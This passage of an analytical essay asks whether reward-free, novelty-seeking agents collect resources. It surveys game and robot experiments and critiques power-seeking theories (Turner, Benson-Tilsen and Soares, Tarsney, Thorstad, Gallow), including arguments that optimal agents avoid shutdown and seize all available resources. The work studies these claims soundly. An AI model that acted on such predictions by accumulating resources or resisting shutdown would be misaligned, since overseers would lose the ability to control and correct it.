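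Matusch and colleagues compared 26 combinations of agent and game. Across all the games, task reward had a correlation of 0.54 with the entropy of the agents' images and 0.41 with the agents' empowerment. Both measures used grey images of 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, which are too coarse to show most inventory icons clearly. Holding items therefore does little to raise an agent's entropy score directly, unlike with the entropy measure that Lidayan and colleagues used in Crafter.

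The correlations are still easy to overestimate. In every game, one agent did nothing and scored lowest on every measure, which raises the correlations. Three of the four games also reward something other than gathering materials.

Entropy correlated much more strongly, at 0.89, with how closely the agents' images matched those of human players. But the Minecraft recordings came from people playing Treechop, so an agent's images would match theirs if it spent its time looking at trees up close, for whatever reason.

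The wood that the novelty-seeking agent collected in Treechop would be easier to interpret with a count of everything the agent broke. If it broke dirt and leaves as readily as tree trunks, the wood was probably a by-product of hitting things. If it preferred trunks, one could repeat the task with trees that change in the same way when chopped but drop no wood, and see whether the agent still chops them.

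## Experiments that separate resources from novelty

Wood that an agent collects in Treechop is better evidence of resource-seeking than wood it collects in Crafter, because nothing in Treechop depends on having wood.

### Why a gated game is a weak test

Suppose a reward-free agent either has a general tendency to acquire resources or only seeks new states. In a gated game, both hypotheses predict that it will collect the item that unlocks progress, so seeing it do so does little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ in an ungated world. The probabilities in the table are illustrative assumptions.

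| World | Chance of collecting with general resource-seeking | Chance without it | Ratio if the agent collects | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Ungated | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.00 | 0.22 |

Each ratio is the factor by which the observation multiplies the odds in favour of general resource-seeking. Someone who started at even odds would be 51% confident after seeing the agent collect the item in the gated game, and 89% confident after seeing it do so in the ungated world. The agent would have to collect the item in 39 out of 39 gated games to provide as much evidence as one ungated result. Even that figure assumes the games are independent, which is unlikely, because an agent that can follow the gates in one game can probably follow them in the next.

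If an agent fails to collect the item in a gated game, the odds that it is resource-seeking halve, so a gated game can more easily provide evidence against resource-seeking than for it. But an agent may also fail because it is poorly trained, which would make it less likely to collect the item whether or not it is resource-seeking.

The ratio of 8 depends on the agent having no other reason to collect the item. If the agent can see its inventory, curiosity about an unfamiliar icon might raise the chance that it collects the item without resource-seeking from 0.1 to 0.6, which would lower the ratio to 1.33. A good experiment therefore has to control the item's novelty as well as the gate.

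### Gates that players can't recognize

The figure of 0.90 assumes that an agent without general resource-seeking discovers what the item opens. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) found in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* that people don't always manage this. They studied Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two items at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. Each new item stays in the inventory permanently. The game has 720 items, but only about one in 75 possible combinations produces anything.

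The researchers call an item empowering if it can be used to make many others. "Human" can be combined with other items to make 83 new ones, while "alien" makes only one, a UFO. This measure is simpler than the empowerment formula used earlier because it counts an item's possible products.

Brändle and colleagues analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players, who received no reward for playing. They compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative the player could have chosen. Players preferred combinations that were likely to produce empowering items (β = 0.38) and, less strongly, items they had seldom used (β = 0.22). A positive β means that a higher value on that measure makes a choice more likely.

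The first preference could partly be a preference for combinations that work, because a failed combination can't produce an empowering item. A second comparison controlled for this by pairing chosen and random combinations that either both worked or both failed. Empowerment still predicted the players' choices, with a β of 0.08, which suggests that players cared about what an item would lead to as well as about getting one. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the second comparison used a different calculation of empowerment.

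The players' decisions to stop support the same conclusion. They were more likely to continue if their recent finds had been empowering (β = 0.41), but less likely if their recent attempts had succeeded (β = −0.31). If players mainly wanted to own more items, we would expect success to encourage them. However, the researchers suggest that players may like to end on a success, which would explain the negative coefficient even if they did care about owning items.

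The researchers built two smaller games to test whether players relied on what the items meant. Both games had the same 345 discoverable items and recipes. Tiny Alchemy used ordinary names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels scrambled the pixels of each picture and replaced the names with nonsense such as "Vode" and "Phrime".

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
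| Average items found | 89 | 28 |
| Preference for empowering items (β) | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Preference for seldom-used items (β) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Players preferred empowering items in Tiny Alchemy but not in Tiny Pixels, where the coefficient for empowerment was slightly negative. The two games had identical recipes, so people apparently have to recognize a gate before it can guide their choices. Tiny Pixels players could still have learned some recipes by trial and error, but they had few successes to learn from.

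Participants in both small games earned $0.10 for each item they discovered. The rate was the same, so payment alone can't explain the difference between the games. But payment directly rewarded acquisition and gave players a financial reason to prefer items that would lead to more items. The researchers acknowledge that they had no unpaid version without meanings, so we don't know what people would do in Tiny Pixels out of curiosity alone.

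Recognizable meanings don't guarantee a preference for empowering items either. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* found that children playing Little Alchemy were less likely than adults to seek empowering items and relied more on uncertainty. The difference shrank with age. Based on a follow-up experiment, the paper attributes the difference to the children's strategies rather than to different ideas about what the items mean.

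The lesson for reward-free agents is that a tech tree can affect their behaviour only once they have some idea of what leads to what. An agent with random initial weights is in much the same position as a Tiny Pixels player, although it may get millions of attempts. Both small games kept the gates, so comparing them can't show whether people would collect items that led nowhere.

### A key that most agents don't use

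Artificial agents can also fail to learn what a key is for. Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, trained agents without task reward in KeyCorridor, a small grid world with a corridor and six rooms. One locked room contains a ball, and the key is in another room. The agent can carry only one object, so it has to put the key down before taking the ball.

The researchers tested a new bonus, DoWhaM, that rewards an agent for making an action work when it usually doesn't. Moving forward usually changes something, whereas trying to pick something up has no effect unless there is an object in front of the agent. For each action a, the method counts the number of times U the agent has tried it and the number of times E it changed the state. The bonus is

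B(a) = (η^(1 − E/U) − 1)/(η − 1),

with η set to 40 in the experiments. If picking up works 1% of the time, a successful pick-up has a bonus of about 0.96. If moving forward works 90% of the time, a successful step has a bonus of about 0.01. The agent receives the bonus only when the action changes the state, and the method divides it by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in that episode. This discourages the agent from repeating the same action over and over.

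After ten million training steps, the DoWhaM agent took the key, entered the locked room and grabbed the ball in 7% of episodes. The RND agent never did. An agent given a bonus for visiting rarely visited states succeeded in 0.4% of episodes, and one trained with RIDE, which rewards large changes in the agent's representation of the state, succeeded in 0.6%. All the agents tried to pick up, drop and open things, but the three other than DoWhaM rarely did so where it would have any effect.

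KeyCorridor has a gate, and the agent's observation includes the object it is carrying. In the earlier key-and-door calculation, this combination gave an agent the most to gain from taking the key. But three of the four bonuses led to almost no success, so the gate wasn't enough for the agent to succeed reliably. The assumed probability of 0.90 describes an agent that has learned how the gate works, and can be far too high for one that hasn't.

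DoWhaM's success doesn't show that novelty leads to acquisition either. In this world, the actions that rarely work are mostly those that handle objects, so the bonus comes close to rewarding the agent for handling them. It also rewards dropping an object, so it gives the agent little reason to keep one. Seurin and colleagues report how often the agent completed the whole sequence but not how often it took the key, so some agents may have picked up the key without going on to the ball.

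### Objects that open nothing

The same researchers also built Playground, a 14-by-14-cell room with keys, balls and boxes in its corners and no goal. The agent starts each episode in the middle and has 200 steps. RND and DoWhaM agents went to the objects and explored the room thoroughly, while the other two mostly stayed near the centre.

Playground comes close to an ungated world, but its layout makes the result hard to interpret. The objects are in the corners, so an agent that covers the whole room will reach them whether or not it seeks them. The objects also changed colour from episode to episode, which gave novelty-seeking agents another reason to look at them. The researchers recorded where the agents went rather than what they picked up. Moving the objects to the centre in half of the runs would have helped separate an interest in objects from an interest in distant cells.

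In another test, BallPit, the agent had to reach an exit through rooms containing objects it didn't need. The researchers compared versions with no objects, one object, three objects, and rooms full of objects except for a clear path. All the agents did worse as the number of objects increased, and only DoWhaM still reached the exit consistently in the fullest version. The researchers argue that performance fell because extra objects multiply the possible states, which makes visits hard to count. If so, useless objects can disrupt exploration even if the agent isn't trying to acquire them. The agents also received a reward at the exit, so the test wasn't reward-free.

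A robot experiment shows more clearly what reward-free agents do with useless objects. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) gave a simulated robot arm six blocks on a table and no task. The blocks unlocked nothing, but their positions were part of the state, so moving them created new states. One agent, much like Plan2Explore, received an intrinsic reward for actions whose results its learned models disagreed about. It often moved, lifted and flipped the blocks. The researchers observe that novelty-seeking agents tend to prefer throwing, flipping and poking objects, because small differences in these actions can lead to very different results.

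The researchers then added a reward for regularity. For each pair of blocks, they recorded the horizontal distances along the two sides of the table. The reward is the negative entropy of these records, so it is higher when the same two distances recur. If three blocks are scattered so that all three pairs differ, the entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. It falls to 0.92 bits if the blocks form an evenly spaced line, because two pairs are then the same distance apart, and to zero if they form a tower.

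The agent rewarded for both novelty and regularity built towers during play. In later tests with specific tasks, the robot built a three-block tower in 75% of attempts using that agent's learned model, compared with 40% using the model from the agent rewarded only for novelty. The novelty-only model did better at throwing (49% against 32%). An agent rewarded only for regularity sometimes arranged the blocks in a line and then left them alone.

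The training signal determined whether the same useless blocks ended up scattered or stacked. A reward for order is enough to explain a finished tower, though someone who saw only the tower might take it for a store of materials. The robot had no inventory, so the experiment couldn't test whether a novelty-seeking agent would keep useless items. It does show that such an agent may handle them often when doing so creates new states.

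### Novelty without resources

An agent can also find novelty where there is nothing to collect. Burda and colleagues tested this with a television in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from a goal and could press a button to switch the television to a random channel. It received both a curiosity reward and a reward for reaching the goal.

The television slowed learning drastically, although the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. If the curiosity reward is the surprise at the next image, −log p, a television that chooses evenly among 32 channels gives 5 bits of reward per press. As with the earlier coin toss, this reward never declines, so the agent can keep pressing the button even though it gains no item, no new room and no lasting influence.

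Seurin and colleagues tested novelty against items more directly. In ColorMaze, an agent had to cross four rooms whose floor colours changed every episode to reach two boxes, one of which hid a key. Agents with the three rival bonuses stayed among the coloured floors, while the DoWhaM agent learned to go straight to the boxes. The rival agents' behaviour is consistent with preferring new sights to useful objects, but they may never have got far enough to learn that the key existed, so we can't conclude that they would have ignored it.

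Agents driven by curiosity can also learn skills that don't involve acquiring anything. Burda and colleagues trained an agent to control the eight joints of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent received no task reward but developed a movement that resembled walking. In a juggling environment with one paddle and two balls, another curious agent learned to intercept and hit the balls when they came near. The researchers counted the bounces to measure how much the agent interacted with its surroundings.

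These cases show that curiosity can produce organized behaviour without a tech tree. They don't test whether curiosity leads agents to acquire things, because the agents had nothing to keep. In the juggling environment, catching and holding a ball would have ended the interaction that made the ball interesting.

### Blocks as stairs and obstacles

Salge and colleagues used empowerment instead of curiosity, and gave the agent something to pick up. They placed it in a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks, with no recipes or tools. The agent could carry one block at a time. On each turn, it could move, pick up or place a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. To choose an action, it estimated the empowerment of each possible result by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different locations where they ended.

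The researchers gave this controller three different bodies and ran each for 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide, three long and eight high.

| Body | How it moves | What it typically did with the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | Can step up one block | Dug them out and built structures like staircases |
| Non-climber | Can't step up | Left them in place |
| Flyer | Can move freely up and down | Dug them out and destroyed them |

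The goal was the same in all three cases, so the differences came from how the blocks affected each body. Stairs let the climber reach higher levels. The flyer could already reach them, so blocks only got in its way. The non-climber couldn't get back up after digging a hole, so it usually stayed where it was.

These results are evidence against a simple link between empowerment and accumulation. Two of the agents picked up many blocks, but neither stockpiled them, partly because the inventory held only one. Another reason is that the researchers counted only the locations an agent could reach, so holding a block added nothing to its empowerment unless the block helped it move. They note that sensors for nearby blocks could give an agent reasons to build other kinds of structures.

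In a second world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Although it had no explicit goal of building a bridge, the agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed, because each step increased the number of places it could reach. The block gated progress in this world, even though no recipe required it.

The block world therefore has gates but no tech tree. The flyer comes closest to an ungated case because carrying a block gives it access to nothing new, and it destroys its blocks. The agent also had an exact model of the world, so it didn't have to discover that blocks could become stairs or bridges. A curious agent that had to learn this might behave differently.

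### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here compares an item that unlocks new content with an otherwise identical item that doesn't. None of them shuffles which items unlock which content, or gives agents free access to that content while keeping the items equally hard to collect. Treechop comes closest to using an inert resource, but it has no matching version in which the wood unlocks something.

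The experiment could use a world with two areas separated by a barrier, with pieces of ore in the first area. In the gated version, the barrier opens when the agent holds a piece of ore. In the ungated version, ore has no effect on the barrier. The ore should look the same, appear in the same places and take the same number of actions to collect in both versions, so that differences in effort can't explain the results.

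If the barrier in the ungated version were open from the start, the agent would have more to explore early on, and might ignore the ore for that reason alone. Pairing the runs would avoid this. The experimenter would record when the barrier opens in each episode of a gated run, then open it at the same time in the corresponding episode of an ungated run, regardless of what the agent is holding. Only the agent in the gated run would then have caused the new area to open.

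The experimenter also has to vary whether the ore itself counts as novel. One way is to give the agent the full image for choosing actions but calculate its novelty reward from an edited image, which hides the inventory and shows each piece of ore as untouched after the agent takes it. This is better than removing the ore from the agent's view, because the agent might then lose track of whether it was carrying any. The block-world agent worked in a similar way, since it had access to the position of every block but counted only its own possible locations.

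Together, these choices give four conditions. The predictions below assume that the agent's novelty reward fades with familiarity, as it does in RND.

| Gate | Ore in the novelty reward? | Prediction if the agent only seeks new states | Prediction with general resource-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Visible | Collects often while the ore or the second area is new | Collects often and continues |
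| Present | Hidden | Collects once it has learned what ore opens, then less as the second area becomes familiar | Collects often and continues |
| Absent | Visible | Collects at first, then loses interest | Collects often and continues |
| Absent | Hidden | Collects only by accident | Collects more often than by accident |

The last condition provides the clearest test, because neither the gate nor the ore's appearance gives a novelty-seeking agent a reason to collect it. The agent might still collect ore by accident, and the sapling results in Crafter show how often an agent can collect something without trying. To measure this, the experimenter could add rocks that take as many actions to break as the ore but leave nothing in the inventory. If the agent mines ore more often than it breaks equally accessible rocks, accidents are an unlikely explanation. Half of the runs should swap the appearance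 of ore and rock, in case the agent prefers one colour.

The third condition would show how much of the collecting is due to the ore being visible. If collecting fades there but continues in the gated conditions for as long as the second area stays interesting, the gate probably sustains it. If collecting continues at the same rate in all four conditions, the objection from game design would be much weaker.

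The experimenter should record how many pieces the agent holds over time, how many it drops and how often it returns for more. A count of pick-ups alone would make the flyer look eager to collect blocks, although it took them to destroy them. The experimenter should also measure coverage by location, so that a full inventory doesn't automatically count as better exploration. Agents should be able to carry many pieces and put them down again, because otherwise the experimenter couldn't tell an agent that had lost interest from one that had no room.

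The gated conditions also show whether the agents can learn to open the barrier. If they never learn to, as happened with most of the bonuses in KeyCorridor, low rates of collecting in the other conditions mean very little. The experimenter would have to train the agents for longer or use a better method before comparing the conditions.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of episodes, because all the episodes in a run come from the same agent as it learns. Ten runs could be enough if the effect is large. With the probabilities assumed for the ungated world, at least five of the ten agents would collect ore regularly in 99.4% of experiments if general resource-seeking were real, and in 0.2% if it weren't. Detecting smaller differences would take many more runs.

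Defenders of the broader claim could object that the last condition is unfair, since even an agent that values resources has no reason to collect something useless. This is reasonable if resource-seeking means pursuing whatever proves useful. But then collecting an item in a gated game shows that the agent has found a use for it, and gives no evidence of a tendency beyond that.

The claim could instead be that agents develop a habit of collecting after training in many worlds where collecting helps them. To test this, an experimenter could train agents in several gated games with different items, then move them to an ungated game with an unfamiliar item. A comparison group would train in equally varied games where items unlocked nothing. If only the agents from gated games collected the new item, and they continued long after they could have learned that it was useless, their training would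 have produced a general habit of collecting. The gates in the earlier games would still be the cause, but the behaviour would no longer depend on a gate in the current game.

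## What theories of power-seeking assume about resources

The instrumental convergence thesis supports the complaint that testing agents with a useless item is unfair. If agents pursue resources because resources help them achieve their goals, the thesis applies only where a gate makes resources useful. Looking for resource-seeking in a game without gates is like checking whether people value money where there is nothing to buy.

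This defence narrows the claim and so changes which results are relevant to it. The narrower claim would exclude both the wood that a novelty-seeking agent collected in Treechop, where wood unlocked nothing, as evidence for the thesis and the neglect of saplings in Crafter as evidence against it. How much the defence covers depends on what the theories behind it prove about resources and what they assume.

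### One final state or three

Turner and colleagues start with an environment whose rules are fixed and ask which actions would be best for most goals. They model a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one final state, and the right branch leads to three, any of which the agent can pick. The agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters.

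If the rewards of the four final states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The probability that the best state is on the right is therefore

3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

If the left branch also leads to three final states, the probability falls to 3/(3 + 3) = 1/2.

The same arithmetic applies to a key. Suppose an agent can settle in any of three rooms if it takes the key, but has to stay in one room if it doesn't. Taking the key is then the better choice for three quarters of randomly drawn goals. If the door is open, the agent can settle in any of the three rooms with or without the key, and taking it is better for only half of the goals. The argument therefore gives no reason to collect a resource that adds no options.

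The figure of one half is based on the assumption that the agent gets only one chance to take the key. If the agent could come back for the key later but could never put it down, taking it would remove options, as in the earlier empowerment example. An agent that cares only about the long run loses nothing by waiting, so leaving the key alone for now would be optimal for every goal, while taking it immediately would be optimal for only half of them.

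The general theorem doesn't require independent draws. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among states. Four different rewards can be arranged on the four final states in 24 ways, and the highest reward is on the right in 18 of them. The theorem guarantees that at least as many arrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller. The result therefore depends on the environment's layout, which the designer chooses in a game.

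An agent's tendency to choose the branch with more final states also depends on how much it values later rewards. Suppose each branch begins with one intermediate state, and the agent cares only about its reward at the next step. Each intermediate state is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the number of final states beyond them doesn't affect which branch the agent is likely to choose.

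Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward the agent could obtain from there across a range of goals, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can move directly to any of n final states, the state's power is n/(n + 1). One final state gives 0.5 and three give 0.75, but the gains soon become tiny: 100 give 0.990 and 200 give 0.995. A branch with 200 final states is still better than a separate branch with 100 for two thirds of goals. The share of goals that favour a branch therefore doesn't measure how much effort an agent would spend to reach it.

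The theory covers survival in much the same way. Turner and colleagues consider Pac-Man without its usual score and treat "game over" as a state that lasts forever. A player who stays alive can still reach many other lasting states, so most reward functions favor not dying at once. If the game restarted after each death, as in the curiosity experiments, dying would not cut the player off from those states, and an agent that optimized only for long-run reward would have no reason of this kind to avoid it. The curious Atari agents seem instead to have avoided death because the start of the game offered little that was new.

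### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues discuss resources only after their proofs, where they "conjecture" that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. They also point out that their results apply only to optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states. In most real tasks, they note, the agent can observe only part of the situation, and learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize.

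Turner later extended the theorems to many decision procedures that aren't optimal, as long as changing a setting such as the goal can redirect what the procedure pursues. But the dissertation's prediction about resources still depends on instrumental convergence holding for the kinds of agents that people go on to build.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that Turner and colleagues offer the step from seeking power to acquiring resources "without extended argument". He argues that an agent's interest in keeping its options open doesn't establish this step, because some ways of taking resources could close options, and valuing options doesn't imply pursuing them regardless of what must be given up. Nor is accumulating resources part of the definition of seeking power, since power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only a better position from which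 to achieve one's goals. Thorstad notes that an agent could want such a position in order to save the whales.

The argument depends on the environment letting an agent with the resource reach everything it could have reached without it, and more. This nearly holds for wood in Crafter, where a player who has gathered some can still do almost everything an empty-handed player can, and can also make a table. It holds there because of Crafter's recipes, and a theorem about optimal agents can't establish it for other environments.

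Thorstad also objects to counting states at all. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. In the earlier example, replacing the one state on the left with nine such states would give the left branch a probability of 9/(9 + 3) = 3/4. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown would now predict that most agents go to Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, the danger is easy to remove. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer draw conclusions just from the number of states.

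The second answer seems more plausible. If the nine states always have the same reward, they count as one, and three quarters of goals favour the right branch again. But this adds an assumption about which differences matter to the agent. Measuring coverage raised a similar problem, because whether a new wood count is a new state depends on the state representation. The problem is easy to overlook in a game, where designers have filled the map with rooms and items that look different and do different things.

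Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so what it would do under most rearrangements of that goal is irrelevant to its behaviour unless training could easily have produced them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of rearrangements of the person's values that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

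Turner and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation as something an observer might be unsure about, but in experiments with reward-free agents, the researchers chose the training signal and so know what it is. A novelty bonus also doesn't fit the theorem's model, because the model's reward function gives each state a fixed number, while RND's bonus for a state shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with it. The theorem therefore can't explain why RND agents took keys in Montezuma's Revenge, although it shows why keys might be useful to agents with many other goals.

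### Resources that are not part of the goal

An earlier model deals with resources directly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions, each with its own state sᵢ. The agent's utility is the sum

U = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ),

where Uᵢ measures how much it likes the final state of region i. Resources are a separate pool. At each step the agent divides its pool among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them.

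In this model, an agent can have a reason to collect resources for what it can do with them, even though owning them adds nothing to its utility and isn't a new state that could attract a novelty-seeker. This is the clearest version of the idea that resources are useful across goals, because the same pool can serve whatever the agent values.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can "burn" a 0 or a 1 anywhere, which destroys the bit and gives one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose it starts without energy in a universe with two regions of four bits each, A and B, and cares only about A. These rules give the results in the table.

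| Region A at the start | Most 1s in A without using B | Most 1s in A using B | Bits it has to burn in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0011 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1111 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, an agent that leaves B alone has to burn two of the bits it cares about to get the energy to change the other two. If it burns all of B instead, it can save all of A. In the last row, A is already perfect, so the agent has no use for energy.

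The theorems reflect this difference. The weaker one applies when collecting resources yields at least as much as it uses and doesn't interfere with the agent's other plans, as with solar panels that produce more energy than making them used. If the agent doesn't care about the region it takes the resources from, at least one of its best strategies involves collecting them. But leaving the region alone may be just as good, as in the last row. The stronger theorem requires that the resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, and it implies that every best strategy involves collecting. A further version allows the agent to care somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

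The stronger theorem thus applies only if the resources make a better outcome possible, a condition that works like a gate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe how to add gates similar to Crafter's. They represent technology by making some actions available only to an agent that holds the right tools, and space travel by giving the agent no influence over distant regions until it has obtained and spent certain resources.

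They conclude that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources under very general assumptions. The word "all" needs care, because in the second row of the table the agent has a use for only two of B's four bits. Burning the other two would bring neither harm nor benefit in this model. Their own result for the bit universe assumes that there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in the region the agent doesn't care about, so the agent always has a use for more energy.

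The model also assumes that an agent is never worse off for having resources, which leaves out the work of storing, carrying or defending them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that the agent is more or less omniscient, and that the model isn't suited to working out when an agent with limited knowledge would start to behave this way. They describe their theorems as mathematically easy and intend them to make an intuition precise.

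### When the prediction is useful

The models so far make detailed assumptions about rewards or regions. Tarsney uses a more general framework, in which an agent makes a series of choices leading to one of several outcomes. The framework represents each position by the set of lotteries it offers, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. A random agent is one whose goals we know almost nothing about. We assume only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

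Tarsney compares positions in four ways, two of which allow outcomes to swap places, much as Turner and colleagues swap rewards.

| How position A compares with position B | Chance that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More than half |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain |
| A offers every lottery that B does and more, after outcomes swap places | At least half |
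| A extends B's lotteries in every direction, after outcomes swap places | More than half |

Money, energy and computing power would belong in the second row if they made an agent better at pursuing any goal. Tarsney regards this as some support for the claim about resources but warns that it involves "quite a bit of idealization". An item that unlocks nothing and isn't itself part of the outcome doesn't change the set of lotteries, so a random agent would be indifferent to acquiring it and could decide by coin toss.

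A useful item fits the first row only if the agent gives up nothing to collect it. If gathering wood takes steps that the agent could have used for something else before its life ends, collecting it closes some possibilities as well as opening others, and perhaps none of the four comparisons applies. Tarsney accepts that most, if not all, real choices involve tradeoffs of this kind.

A better definition of power can't completely remove the difficulty. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome except one will choose the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, over the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that likes only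 one outcome will choose the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position agents will tend to choose. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no ranking of all positions can predict the choices of random agents in every case.

The thesis predicts much more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so differences between goals matter less. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, where even the strongest can't hope for such control and pursuing power is risky. An agent deciding whether to make a pickaxe is nowhere near absolute power, so its choice depends on what the pickaxe unlocks and what making it uses up.

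### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The drawbacks of acquiring resources are also central to the philosophical case against the thesis. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes things that would be useful to have from things worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. An artificial agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop, since that would delay the milk.

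One answer is that acquiring resources could have such small downsides for a superintelligent agent that they wouldn't matter. Gallow replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about its desires. That seems right for an agent with arbitrary desires, but the objection is less of a problem for reward-free agents, because we know that they miss out on novelty when they spend time on familiar things. Collecting wood in Crafter has a small downside by that standard, since a player needs no tool to get it.

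Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and provide more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Gallow allows that seeking later choices may coincide with acquiring resources in a particular decision. A gate makes the two coincide. Gallow and the defender of gated games therefore agree about a key that opens a door, but disagree about whether that case supports a conclusion about resources in general.

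Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* focuses on an earlier step, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Whether that is true depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit between an action and a goal, and argues that neither supports the claim. Because the claim is about almost all goals, Sharadin acknowledges that one goal for which resources are useless would not refute it.

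In an example Sharadin uses to explain reasons for action, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. The example also fits the objection from game design, because an item that unlocks nothing is like the umbrella with holes. A player might still pick up such an item out of curiosity, but could not expect it to help with anything else.

Tarsney partly answers this case. If a position is better in the sense given in the second row of the table above, a random agent will almost certainly make some sacrifice or take some risk to reach it. The result doesn't establish how large a sacrifice, or that real resources put agents in such positions. Tarsney also points out that Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that existing support for the thesis is too weak, not that artificial agents won't seek power.

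### What a gated game can test

The theories describe what would be best for an agent that already understands its environment. A learner first has to find out that wood makes tables or that a key opens a door, and it may fail, as most of the agents in KeyCorridor did. The theorems leave out the step from a resource being useful to an agent pursuing it, and an agent that learns to use a gate provides evidence about that step.

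A single reward-free agent can't show that the behaviour is common to many goals, however, because seeking novelty is only one goal. A closer test of Turner and colleagues' argument would put many agents in the same game and give each a random reward for where it ends up. If the game has three rooms to settle in and a key that agents can take only at the start, about three quarters of them should take the key when a locked door confines those without it to one room. About half should take it when the door is open. If the share stayed near three quarters, option-counting wouldn't explain why so many agents still took the key.

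An agent might also collect resources out of learned habit. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Gated training had apparently taught it to keep collecting keys even when doing so was no longer useful, although this agent, unlike those in Crafter, had a task reward. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

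An experiment inside a gated game cannot show how common gates are in other environments. Most of Crafter's items lead to further content because Hafner wrote the rules that way, so an agent learning to use them is not evidence about what proportion of items would do so in another world.

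## Whether resources open up new states outside games

In Crafter, a player without wood soon runs out of new things to do. Elsewhere, an agent may find something new just by walking on or waiting. The result from Crafter carries over to another setting only if several conditions hold there:

- Some new states at the agent's scale, meaning states it could reach and tell apart in the time it has, are out of reach without the resource.
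- The agent has exhausted the novelty it can get more cheaply, or its training signal ignores that novelty.
- The agent can find out what the resource opens.
- The new states are worth more to the agent than the time and effort of getting the resource.
- The agent's state representation registers the difference between the new states and the old ones.

A game designer takes care of most of this. Outside games, a setting can easily meet some of the conditions and fail the others.

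### A laboratory, a web crawler and a household robot

Three imaginary reward-free agents serve as examples here. A laboratory agent plans chemistry experiments and could spend part of its budget on a better microscope. A web crawler follows links and reads the pages it finds, and it could acquire more storage. A household robot moves around a flat that has one locked cupboard, with the key in a drawer.

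| Condition | Laboratory agent and microscope | Web crawler and storage | Household robot and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states require the resource | Yes, for details too small for the old microscope | Rarely, since links lead to more pages | Yes, but only inside one cupboard |
| Cheaper novelty has run out | Not while there are untried mixtures | No, because people keep adding pages | Not if rearranged objects count as new |
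| The agent can discover the gate | Hardly by chance, more easily from a manual | There is hardly a gate to discover | Probably, by trying the key in the lock |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Perhaps, if delivery is quick | Not if it can read pages without keeping them | Perhaps, since the key is close but the gain is small |
| The representation registers the difference | Only if it keeps fine detail | Depends on how it compares pages | Only if it includes what is in the cupboard |

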